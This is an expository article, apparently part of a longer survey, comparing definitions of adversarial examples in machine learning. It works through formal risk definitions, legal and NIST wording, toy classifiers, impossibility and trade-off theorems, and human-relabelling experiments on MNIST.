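Gilmer and colleagues aim their criticism at papers that claim to improve security. They suggest that researchers could instead present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning in general. Errors that an optimisation procedure finds are still errors and are worth removing whether or not anyone would exploit them. Goodfellow, a co-author, adds in a footnote that such work is useful basic research and may later have implications for security.

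He explains its value with the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. A model can also get the right answers on a test set for the wrong reasons, and a small perturbation is a good way to check for this because the correct answer is hardly in doubt. The test needs no attacker, and the result would be just as worrying if a computer had found the perturbation by accident. For this test, the formulas that compare labels are more useful than a definition based on intent.

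A model that fails the test isn't safe from freer attackers either. But passing it guarantees little, as the background experiment shows.

The paper's main text argues that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. The paper also includes a dissent from Goodfellow, one of its authors, who says volume is usually irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method produces just one altered image for each original, so its images together occupy no volume, yet they fool most undefended models. He thinks it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models.

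He also argues that the choice between two models should depend on how often attackers are present. The paper compares an undefended ImageNet classifier with a hardened one, which was more accurate under attack but less accurate on clean images. The hardened model is the better choice only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of its inputs. That figure is uncertain because a better attack could lower either model's accuracy.

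### Meaningless images, selected photographs and accidental noise

Three kinds of input show what follows from making intent part of the definition.

In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues described fooling images, which mean nothing to people but are confidently labelled by a network as a familiar object. The blog post *When DNNs go wrong* (2017) begins its survey of adversarial examples with their paper, so some writers count these images as adversarial examples. They meet the condition about intent because somebody made them on purpose. It is less clear that the network has made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues note that it is philosophically difficult to say what the real object class is when an image doesn't show a real object.

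The difficulty often disappears when the model has a practical task. If a meaningless pattern unlocks a stolen phone, that is a mistake whatever the pattern depicts, because the phone is supposed to reject anyone but the owner. The same is true of any classifier that can refuse to answer. Goodfellow suggests including this option in the rules of the game.

Hendrycks and colleagues collected natural adversarial examples, unaltered photographs they selected because models misclassify them. "Designed" is an awkward word for these, since the photographers may not have meant to fool anything. Under Gilmer and colleagues' reading, however, an adversary only has to supply the input, and someone can attack a model by choosing a photograph it misclassifies. If the definition required success, such a collection would be hard to use for comparing models, because a photograph would stop being an adversarial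 example whenever a better model classified it correctly.

Under these definitions, whether random noise produces an adversarial example depends on intent. If a faulty camera adds specks to a picture and the model misreads it, the picture isn't an adversarial example, because nobody intended the error. If someone keeps adding random specks until the model fails, the final picture is one, even if it matches the camera's picture pixel for pixel. The distinction matters to whoever runs the system, because blocking a user's account can stop an attacker but does nothing about a faulty camera. It is inconvenient for an engineer, who has to fix the same weakness in both cases.

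The table compares how the definitions treat these inputs and some earlier examples. "If close" means the change must be within the chosen distance limit. The perception column uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and the attacker column uses the 2017 definition.

| Input | Error-region | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Perception | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda with faint noise, labelled "gibbon" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
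| The same attack on a model that still answers "panda" | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stop sign with visible stickers, misread | Yes | If close | If close | No | Yes |
| Malicious PDF, altered but still working, labelled "benign" | Yes | If close | If close | Does not apply | Yes |
| Unaltered photograph, selected because the model misreads it | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Meaningless image made from scratch, labelled with confidence | Only if rejecting it is the correct answer | No | No | No | Only if rejecting it is the correct answer |
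| Recognisable picture with accidental noise, misread | Yes | If close | If close | If nobody can see the noise | No |

The table assumes that the model classified the original stop sign, PDF and picture correctly. It also assumes that an altered version differs from its original, so a misclassified photograph doesn't count as an altered version of itself.

The error-region and attacker columns each have five unqualified "yes" entries, but not for the same five inputs. Only the attacker definition includes a failed attack, and only it excludes the accidental noise whatever its size.

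### Definitions in law and official guidance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists the vulnerabilities that technical measures must address "where appropriate", including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion".

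This is close to OpenAI's wording, without "attacker" and "intentionally", and is the same kind of definition. The input must have a purpose, but it doesn't have to succeed, resemble an original or escape notice. The article doesn't specify how to decide what counts as a mistake, or how often a system may fail and still comply. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage.

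Accidental errors come under a different paragraph, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates adversarial causes of unexpected outputs from natural ones, such as a change in the kind of data a model receives. A picture spoilt by a faulty camera and an identical picture from an attacker therefore fall under different paragraphs. The paragraph on attacks refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is less clear how the Act treats an authorised user who gives a system a deceptive input.

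The Commission published this text before the EU amended the Act in 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the amendment postponed the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left their obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect.

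NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance, and one of its aims is to standardise terms. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless describe adversarial examples in three different ways:

| Text | Wording | Intent required? | Success required? | Original required? | Limit on the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | Yes | No | No | No |
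| NIST glossary | "A modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" | Not stated | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST on stages of learning | "similar to the original sample", but altering predictions "to the attacker's choices" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST on evasion attacks | "samples whose classification can be changed to an arbitrary class" | Yes | Yes | Yes | "often" minimal |

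The glossary entry is closest to the error-region definition, since "misclassification" implies a correct answer, but it also requires a modified input. The word "misbehavior" extends the definition to models that do more than assign labels. The entry doesn't mention intent, so a picture with accidental noise could qualify, and it doesn't specify who determines the correct class.

The other two NIST descriptions belong to the prediction-change family, because they refer to a change in the model's answer rather than an error. They also describe an attacker who picks the new class, which excludes attackers who would accept any wrong answer, such as the boxing pirate. Read literally, the description in the section on evasion attacks fits the input before the attack, since that is the input whose classification "can be changed".

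None of the three covers all the real attacks that the same document reports. Some of the people who tried to fool ID.me presented a picture or video of someone else, not necessarily a modified one. A company that tested its system only against the glossary's "modified testing sample" could miss that attack.

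## What the definitions say about the same classifier

Two testers can correctly apply two of these definitions to the same system and report different failure rates. A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows how much the rates can differ. Its input is a single number x, drawn uniformly from the range −1 to 1. The true label c(x) is 1 if x is 0 or more, and 0 otherwise. The model's boundary is slightly too high, so it outputs 1 only if x is 0.2 or more. An attacker can move x by up to 0.1 in either direction.

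### A boundary in the wrong place

The range has length 2, so the probability that x falls in any stretch is half the length of that stretch. The model is wrong between 0 and 0.2, which gives an ordinary error rate of 0.10. The adversarial risk is the probability that the attacker can succeed from a random x:

- Error-region: the attacker has to land between 0 and 0.2, where the model is wrong. This is possible from anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, so the risk is 0.20.
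- Prediction-change: the attacker has to cross the model's boundary at 0.2. This is possible from anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, so the risk is 0.10.
- Corrupted-instance: if x is 0 or more, its label is 1, and the attacker has to land below 0.2 to get the answer 0. This is possible from anywhere between 0 and 0.3. If x is negative, the attacker would have to reach 0.2 to get the answer 1, which is too far. The risk is 0.15.

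An attacker who moves x from 0.15 to 0.25 changes the model's answer from 0 to 1. This is a successful attack under the prediction-change definition, even though the true label was 1 all along and the move corrected the model's answer. Moving x from −0.05 to 0.05 changes the true label from 0 to 1 but leaves the model's answer at 0. The result is adversarial only under the error-region definition.

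The definition in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* excludes existing mistakes and changes of the true label, and it counts fewer inputs than any of these. The model was already wrong about inputs between 0 and 0.2, so only those between 0.2 and 0.3 qualify, and the risk is 0.05. Diochnos and colleagues describe a similar hybrid, in which the answer must differ from both c(x) and c(x'). If someone redraws a 3 as a 7 and the model answers "8", the hybrid counts the case because the answer differs from both labels, but *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* excludes it because the true label has changed.

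The table adds a perfect classifier and one that answers 1 to everything:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Error-region | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Label-preserving only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 from 0.2 upwards | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The constant classifier, which ignores its input, scores best of the three on prediction change, and the perfect classifier scores no better than the one with the misplaced boundary. Wang, Webb and Rainforth reject prediction change as an overall measure for this reason. The constant classifier's label-preserving risk is also zero, but Suggala and colleagues add this risk to the ordinary error, which brings the classifier's total to 0.50.

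The corrupted-instance column ranks the three classifiers sensibly, but the ranking depends on how far the attacker can move x. If the limit is 0.6, the perfect classifier's corrupted-instance risk rises to 0.60, because the attacker can move every input within 0.6 of the boundary across it. The constant classifier's risk stays at 0.50, so it ranks above the perfect one.

Even with the limit at 0.1, this measure gives the same risk, 0.10, to the perfect classifier and to one with its boundary at 0.1, which is wrong on 5% of inputs. No classifier can have a lower risk, because each input between −0.2 and 0 can be paired with the input 0.2 above it. The attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and whichever class the model assigns to that point is wrong for one of the two. Recent theory still uses this measure. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025)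 assigns a penalty of 1 whenever an attacker can move an input into the opposite class, and calls a classifier that minimises the average penalty an adversarial Bayes classifier. Both classifiers here meet that definition.

The corrupted-instance risk also combines two kinds of failure, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) separate in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. One is the ordinary error, and the other is the "boundary error", which comes from inputs that the model gets right but an attacker can push across its boundary. For the model with its boundary at 0.2, the ordinary error is 0.10 and the boundary error is 0.05. A developer who sees only the total of 0.15 can't tell whether to work on accuracy or on stability.

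### Rules that demand too much

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on monotone conjunctions, rules that output "yes" for a string of bits only if every bit on a list is 1. They write |h| for the number of bits on the model's list and |c| for the number on the true rule's list. They measure robustness as the average number of bits an attacker has to flip.

Under prediction change, this average is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|). In a random string, about half of the listed bits are 0, and the attacker must set all of these to 1 to get a "yes". The small second term covers the rare string that already gets a "yes", where one flip is enough to change the answer. Under the error-region definition, the average is at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|) whenever the two rules differ.

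Suppose strings have 100 bits. The model outputs "yes" only if all of them are 1, but the true rule requires only ten particular bits to be 1. Changing the model's output takes about 50 bit flips. Causing a mistake takes at most 11 and typically about five, because the attacker only has to set those ten bits to 1, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the model still outputs "no". The model looks very stable because it almost never outputs "yes", which also makes these mistakes easy to cause.

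Learning algorithms do produce such rules. The algorithm FIND-S starts with every bit on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a training example labelled "yes". Diochnos and colleagues trained it on 7,232 random strings of 100 bits, repeating this 500 times for each of 30 sizes of true rule. When the true rule had 20 bits or more, fewer than one string in a million was a "yes" example, so the training data almost never contained one and the list almost always stayed at 100 bits. The learned rules had an ordinary error rate below 0.0001. Their robustness was about 50 flips under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but under the error-region definition it was only about half the number of bits in the true rule, or ten flips for a 20-bit rule.

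For true rules of eight bits or fewer, the disagreement reversed. FIND-S found the rule exactly, so its error-region robustness was infinite, while the prediction-change formula gives an eight-bit rule a robustness of only about four flips.

A second algorithm kept its lists to at most eight bits. When the true rule had 20 bits or more, the three measures nearly agreed, because the model's own list was now the shorter one, and it determines the number of flips under all three definitions. So whether the choice of definition matters for a learned rule depends on whether the rule errs by listing too many bits or too few, which a tester can't tell from the ordinary error rate.

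### Theorems that every classifier is vulnerable

According to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), the variety of definitions makes it hard to compare approaches. Impossibility theorems are especially hard to compare because their conclusions can sound alike but mean different things.

Diochnos and colleagues proved that an attacker can raise the error rate from 1% to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits of each n-bit string. The proof starts from the set of strings that the model gets wrong and measures how fast this set grows when one adds every string within one flip, then two flips, and so on. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how sets expand, shows that growth is slowest when the set is a ball, such as the 1% of strings with the fewest 1s.

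In that slowest case, the set is the 1% of strings with the fewest 1s. The number of 1s in a random string averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2, so strings in the set are at least 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.17√n, below the average. Half of all strings have no more 1s than the average, so about 1.17√n flips are enough to move any of them into the set. Reaching 99% of strings takes twice as many flips.

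Greater accuracy helps little. By the same formula, a model that is wrong on one string in a million still reaches a 50% error rate after about 2.4√n flips, only twice as many as before, even though its initial error rate is 10,000 times lower. But if the model is never wrong, the starting set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply.

Under prediction change, the argument holds even if the model makes no errors, because it expands the set of strings that get the other answer. If the model answers "yes" to half of all strings, about 0.34√n flips are enough to change its answer on half of them. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 34 flips, compared with 117 to get half of them misclassified. The new answers may all be correct, as with the program that counts 1s.

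Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a bound of this second kind for images. They assume that a generator turns d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into an image. The generator is smooth, in the sense that moving the d numbers by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. For each image, they measure how far away the nearest generated image with a different answer is. If no answer covers more than half of all images, the share of images for which this distance is at most η is at least

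1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, the share is 83%. The typical size of an image on the same scale is at least √(d−1). With L = 1 and d = 10,000, an attacker can therefore change the answer on at least 83% of images by moving each one a distance of 2, or about 2% of the typical size.

Because the formula contains no true labels, it holds for every way of sorting the images into classes, including the correct one. Applied to the oracle instead of the classifier, the theorem shows that a change of at most 2L alters the true label of at least 83% of images, provided that no true class covers more than half of them. On such data the label-preservation assumption fails for most images, so a change in the classifier's answer is poor evidence of a mistake. Fawzi and colleagues recognise this and say that either small perturbations can fool people too, or smooth generators with many random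 inputs describe natural images badly.

They also prove that two classifiers with few errors share perturbations that change both answers, and offer this as an explanation of why attacks transfer between models. One of the two classifiers can again be the oracle, in which case the shared perturbation changes the true label along with the model's answer.

Mahloujifar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the proofs by Fawzi and colleagues extend to the error-region definition. The extended proofs must start from a set of misclassified images. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of images, the same inequality implies that at least 37% of all images are within 2L of a misclassified one. That is still a serious vulnerability, but the figure is less than half of 83%, and it falls to zero if the classifier makes no errors.

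### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on unaltered inputs than ordinary ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training could improve this accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it with the full datasets. They also constructed an artificial task on which any robust classifier must lose accuracy.

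In this task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of d weak features equals η times y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but with η = 3/√d, their average has the same sign as y about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

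The attacker can shift every feature by 2η, which is 0.06 if d is 10,000. This moves the centre of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so the average of the weak features has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

In this setup, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is right on at most 19% of inputs under attack. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of unaltered inputs. A classifier with a total error rate of 1% must get at least four fifths of these right, which means following the weak features over the strong one. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look just like these, with the strong feature pointing to y and the weak features pointing away from it. The classifier again follows the weak features, so it is right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all inputs. On the remaining 5%, every feature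 now points to the wrong label. Spreading the errors differently doesn't raise the total. In general, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so the limit is 76% at 96% ordinary accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures.

This argument uses the corrupted-instance definition, since it keeps y as the correct answer however far the attacker moves the weak features. But some unaltered inputs, like the altered one, also have a strong feature of +1 and weak features averaging −η, and the odds that their label is −1 are more than three million to one. If c(x') is the label that such inputs normally have, the attack has changed the true label, and the accurate classifier is right to change its answer. The argument therefore fails under the error-region definition because it assumes that x' keeps the label y of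 x.

Tsipras and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this, because they have in mind perturbations that people would be expected to ignore. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone adds faint noise that is statistically associated with dogs. On this reading, the oracle uses something like the strong feature, and the accurate classifier is wrong about the altered picture. The theorem doesn't establish which reading is correct, because the artificial task specifies how labels produce features but contains no oracle for altered inputs.

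Suggala and colleagues change the definition so that an altered input counts only if a reference classifier keeps its answer on it. They minimise the ordinary error plus λ times this label-preserving risk, where the developer chooses the weight λ. They prove that if the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, every minimiser is equally accurate, whatever λ is. In the task with strong and weak features, the most accurate classifier changes its answer under the attack, so the altered inputs don't count and accuracy no longer conflicts with robustness. However, a person who relies on the strong feature is not the most accurate classifier. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off returns if such a person is the reference, and that a large λ then makes the model closer to the reference but less accurate.

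The one-dimensional example also shows what goes wrong without the label-preserving condition. With λ = 2, the perfect classifier has no ordinary error but an extra risk from perturbations of 0.10, so its total is 0 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. Moving the boundary from 0 to 0.1 raises the ordinary error to 0.05 but lowers the extra risk to 0.05, for a total of 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.15. A developer minimising this total would therefore prefer the wrong boundary to the correct one. With the condition restored, the perfect classifier's total is zero.

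This happens only if some inputs lie within ε of the true boundary. In an experiment with two squares of data and a margin of 1 on either side of the boundary, Suggala and colleagues randomly mislabelled 30% of the points, so no classifier could have an error rate below 0.30. Minimising the older objective gave exactly that rate for every ε up to 1, but the error could be higher for larger ε.

Ordinary training still isn't enough under their definition, however. They construct a classifier that puts very small weights on many irrelevant features. Its error rate is within two percentage points of the best possible, yet an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of inputs without changing the true label. A classifier can be highly accurate without this weakness, but a developer has to train for both.

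Chowdhury and Urner (2021) instead object to the fixed limit in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. In their simplest example, the data consist of two points, labelled 0 and 1, that are closer together than the attacker's limit. The perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, the worst possible, because the attacker can move either point to where the classifier gives the opposite answer. A constant classifier has a risk of 1/2, the best possible. A training method that approaches the lowest risk as the amount of data grows will therefore produce a classifier that is wrong half the time.

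They prove that the limit reduces accuracy only slightly if few inputs lie near the boundary. If at most 10% of inputs lie within r of the best classifier's boundary, then minimising the corrupted-instance risk for r lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points. In the one-dimensional example, exactly 10% of inputs lie that close, and the tied classifier with its boundary at 0.1 is five points less accurate than the best classifier.

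Their replacement has no fixed limit. The model must classify x correctly, and its output must stay constant at least as far from x as the perfect classifier's does. A perfect classifier always passes this test, but almost any other fails it badly. Suppose the one-dimensional model has its boundary at 0.001. For x = 0.9, the perfect classifier's output is constant out to a distance of 0.9, but the model's is constant only to 0.899. This input therefore counts as a failure, as does every other positive input. The risk is 0.50, the same as for the classifier that always outputs 1.

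Chowdhury and Urner propose a less strict version for real datasets. The model has to keep the label of x only within a fraction, such as half, of the distance to the nearest example with a different label. With plenty of data, the model with its boundary at 0.2 has a risk of 0.20, the one with its boundary at 0.001 has a risk of 0.001, and the constant classifier stays at 0.50. This version is more practical than a definition that refers to the perfect classifier, because it needs only the labels in the dataset. They also prove that a simple learner, which copies the label of the nearest example, still approaches perfect accuracy when its training data is expanded to include the points within that fraction of the distance, as long as each input has only one possible label. The title of the published version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022), states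 their conclusion.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) also redefines robustness, because under the objective of Mądry and colleagues, a model that reproduces the true label probabilities exactly may not be the most robust model for its own data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* keeps the usual definition. It argues that real image datasets have enough space between classes for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and attributes the lost accuracy to current training methods. The two-point example and the task with weak features have no such space, so they can't show whether accuracy and robustness conflict for photographs. That depends on whether the allowed changes keep the true label in real data.

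### What a learner can find out from examples

Even if a classifier that meets a definition exists, it may be impossible to learn from a reasonable number of examples. Theorists who study this call a model "exact in the ball" if it gives every altered input its true label, as the error-region definition requires. They call it "constant in the ball" if it gives every altered input the label of the original, as the corrupted-instance definition requires.

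Exactness is much harder to learn than constancy. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) sums up an earlier result as showing that robust learning is generally impossible if the learner has to succeed for every source of data. Suppose every training example is the string 000 with the label "no", and two candidates for the true rule agree on 000 but disagree on 001. The learner can't work out which candidate is right from any number of these examples. Any answer it gives on 001 is wrong under one of them, and an attacker can reach 001 by flipping one bit. Under constancy, the learner can answer "no" everywhere near 000 and never be marked wrong.

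The difficulty remains when the data source is less contrived. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, consider monotone conjunctions on random strings, one of the easiest learning problems when there is no attacker. They prove that no efficient learner can be exact in the ball once the number of bits an attacker can flip grows faster than the logarithm of the string's length.

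The proof compares two rules with no bits in common. Suppose that each rule requires 40 particular bits to be 1 and that the attacker can flip 20 bits. A random string satisfies a given rule with a probability of about one in a trillion, so a million training examples will almost certainly all have the label "no" and can't be used to distinguish the rules. But about 56% of random strings have no more than 20 zeros among the first rule's 40 bits. From any of these, the attacker can reach a string that satisfies the first rule and, almost always, not the second. The model's answer on that string must be wrong under one of the two rules. Averaged over both rules, the model's error-region risk is therefore at least about 28%, whatever learning algorithm is used.

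The last step fails under the corrupted-instance definition because the two rules disagree only on strings that the attacker has altered, and this definition doesn't use the true labels of those strings. A model that always answers "no" has a corrupted-instance risk of about one in a trillion, whichever rule is true, even though it doesn't solve the learning problem.

Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), shows that the number of examples needed for exactness grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip. This holds for monotone conjunctions and for any richer family of rules that contains them, including linear classifiers.

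Positive results for constancy rely on help that is easier to provide. In work by Montasser and colleagues that the 2022 paper describes, the learner can use a "perfect attack oracle". Given a model and a labelled input, the oracle returns an altered input on which the model's answer differs from that label, if one exists. With this help, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes a learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time. The oracle is an idealised version of the search in adversarial training, so it needs no true labels for the altered inputs it creates.

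The theorem also assumes that some rule in the family is constant in every ball and always right about the originals. Such a rule can exist only if inputs with different labels are at least twice the attacker's limit apart, as Chowdhury and Urner point out. They also cite proofs that learning to be constant can take arbitrarily many more examples than learning to be accurate.

For exactness, the equivalent of the attack oracle would have to know c(x') for every altered input it returned. With the string 000, one such label would be enough, because the learner could ask whether 001 is a "yes" and rule out one of the candidates.

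## Whether a small change keeps the true label

Copying an original input's label to every point in a norm ball is safe only if c(x') = c(x) for every x' within the attacker's reach, which is called the label-preservation assumption. An ordinary experiment can't reveal where this assumption fails, because nobody checks whether the altered inputs still have the original true label.

### When the label changes and the answer does not

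Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the invariance-based adversarial example, an input altered so that its true label changes but the model's output doesn't. They set no limit on the size of the change. The usual kind of adversarial example, where the output changes and the true label stays the same, is sensitivity-based.

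To make such examples, they built an image network that can also run backwards. It turns a photograph into an equally long list of numbers. Only a thousand of these numbers, the class scores, determine its answer. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards to get a new picture. The new pictures looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, compared with 24.7% to 30.4% for three standard networks. A gradient search produced similar pictures for a standard network that can't run backwards.

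The same picture can be an example of either kind, depending on the original. Suppose a model reads a certain 7 as a 3. Compared with another 7 that the model gets right, the answer has changed and the label hasn't. Compared with a 3 that it gets right, the label has changed and the answer hasn't. Without a distance limit, an attacker who starts from an 8 can therefore pick any ordinary digit that the model happens to misread as an 8. Tramèr and colleagues call this attack trivial and add a limit. In their version, the model must be right about x, and x' must meet three conditions:

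1. The model's answer stays the same: h(x') = h(x).
2. The true label changes to another class: c(x') ≠ c(x), and x' is still recognisable as something.
3. x' is within ε of x.

The prediction-change definition requires h(x') ≠ h(x), so it excludes these inputs, for which h(x') = h(x). Like the redrawn 3 that a model still classifies as a 3, they are adversarial only under the error-region definition. A stronger attack or a better proof doesn't change this, because a certificate proves that h(x') = h(x) throughout the ball.

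A model can be very robust because it ignores something that people see. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. If the original image has only black and white pixels, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.4 (an ℓ∞ limit) can't alter the rounded image, so the classifier gives the same answer for every allowed change. But people can see a grey stroke of 0.4 on a black background, and such a stroke can turn one digit into another. The paper shows a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding.

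The same paper tests a classifier that predicts which of two concentric spheres a point is on, in 500 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it is still right on nearly all test points. Here, a sensitivity-based attack starts with a point on the outer sphere and slides it along the sphere, so that more of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, until the classifier labels it "inner". An invariance-based attack starts with a point on the inner sphere and lengthens it in the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, while the classifier still labels it "inner". Each attack works from only one of the spheres, so a tester who tries only sensitivity-based attacks will find no errors around inner points.

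### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption on MNIST. Their automated attack looks for the smallest change that gives a digit a new class, without using any classifier:

1. Take an original digit x, such as an 8, and all the training images that show a different digit.
2. Rotate, shift, slant and resize these images by small amounts that shouldn't change what they show, and keep the version closest to x.
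3. For an ℓ∞ limit, move each pixel of x towards that version by at most ε.
4. For the ℓ0 distance, find the pixels that differ substantially, group them into patches, and copy over only the patches needed to make x look like the new digit. A generative network scores the candidates.

They made 100 examples for each norm and limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original. On 98 of 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the same label. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

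| Limit on the change | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 25 of the 784 pixels | 55% | Not reported |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These are minimum figures for how many digits have another class within reach, because a better attempt might succeed where one failed. Copying a digit's label to every image within 0.4 of it can also give contradictory labels. In Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits, the closest 4 and 9 were 0.76 apart in ℓ∞ distance. The image halfway between them is 0.38 from each, so it would be labelled both a 4 and a 9.

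Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the digits that people had relabelled. In the table, "robust accuracy" is the usual score, measured against the original labels under a standard attack. "Agreement" is how often the network gave relabelled digits the same label as people. ABS compares an image with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS does so after rounding the pixels.

| Network | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agreement, ε = 0.4 |
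|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

At 0.3, the two networks with the best usual scores agreed with people on none of the relabelled digits, and the undefended network agreed most often. These figures are rough because they come from only about 20 images at 0.3 and 40 at 0.4. But the pattern is expected, since a network that has learned to keep its answer under any change of 0.3 will also keep it when the change produces a new digit.

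One network's developers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, it gives the correct original label under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the automated examples, but its label matched people's on only 60% of them (63% in the paper's detailed results) and on only 12% of the digits altered by hand.

The proof is correct, and it is the reason for the poor result. If the network can't change its answer on 87% of digits, and a person can change the class of 88% of them, both must be true of at least 75%. The network is bound to be wrong on these. (This assumes that the 50 digits altered by hand are typical of the test set.)

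### Why no single distance fits

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs of the same class are closer to x than any input of another class. Pixel norms aren't aligned. Replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in ℓ2 distance, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A model that keeps its label under every change up to a limit below 19 can still fail on the harmless noise, but if the limit is 19 or more, the model has to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

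If a distance is misaligned at an input x, no limit on that distance includes all the harmless changes to x and nothing else, even if the limit is chosen separately for x. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a new class. Because the distance is misaligned at x, some harmless change is at least as large as ε*(x). A limit below ε*(x) leaves out this harmless change, and a limit large enough to include it also includes a change of class.

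They also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, any new input can be classified correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example, because that example must be from the same class. Ten labelled digits would therefore be enough to classify every digit correctly. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

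Alignment is a very demanding condition because it requires every 4, however it is written, to be closer to a given 4 than any 9 is. A tester can copy labels safely within any ball small enough to contain no other class, and even a misaligned distance can provide such a ball. The lemma therefore rules out a distance limit that captures robustness completely, but not one within which labels can be copied safely.

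A network can ignore visible changes of class and still do well on a test set, which Tramèr and colleagues explain by the way people prepare datasets. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so images halfway between a 4 and a 9 hardly ever occur. A feature can then predict the label in the dataset without being what makes the label true. They suggest that the number of bright pixels is such a feature. It is fairly predictive of an 8 in MNIST, and ℓ∞ changes of 0.4 barely affect it, but it is presumably a poor guide to whether handwriting in general shows an 8.

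They also give an artificial example. One feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second feature is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in, say, 99% of the dataset. A model that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of 99% even if the attacker can change every feature by 0.99, because a change of that size can't reverse the second feature's sign. But it can reverse the sign of the first feature, which changes the true label and not the model's output, so the attacker can make the model wrong on every input.

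One proposed remedy is to vary irrelevant features during training. Networks trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits. But networks that were also trained to resist large ℓ∞ changes agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

### Photographs at the usual limit

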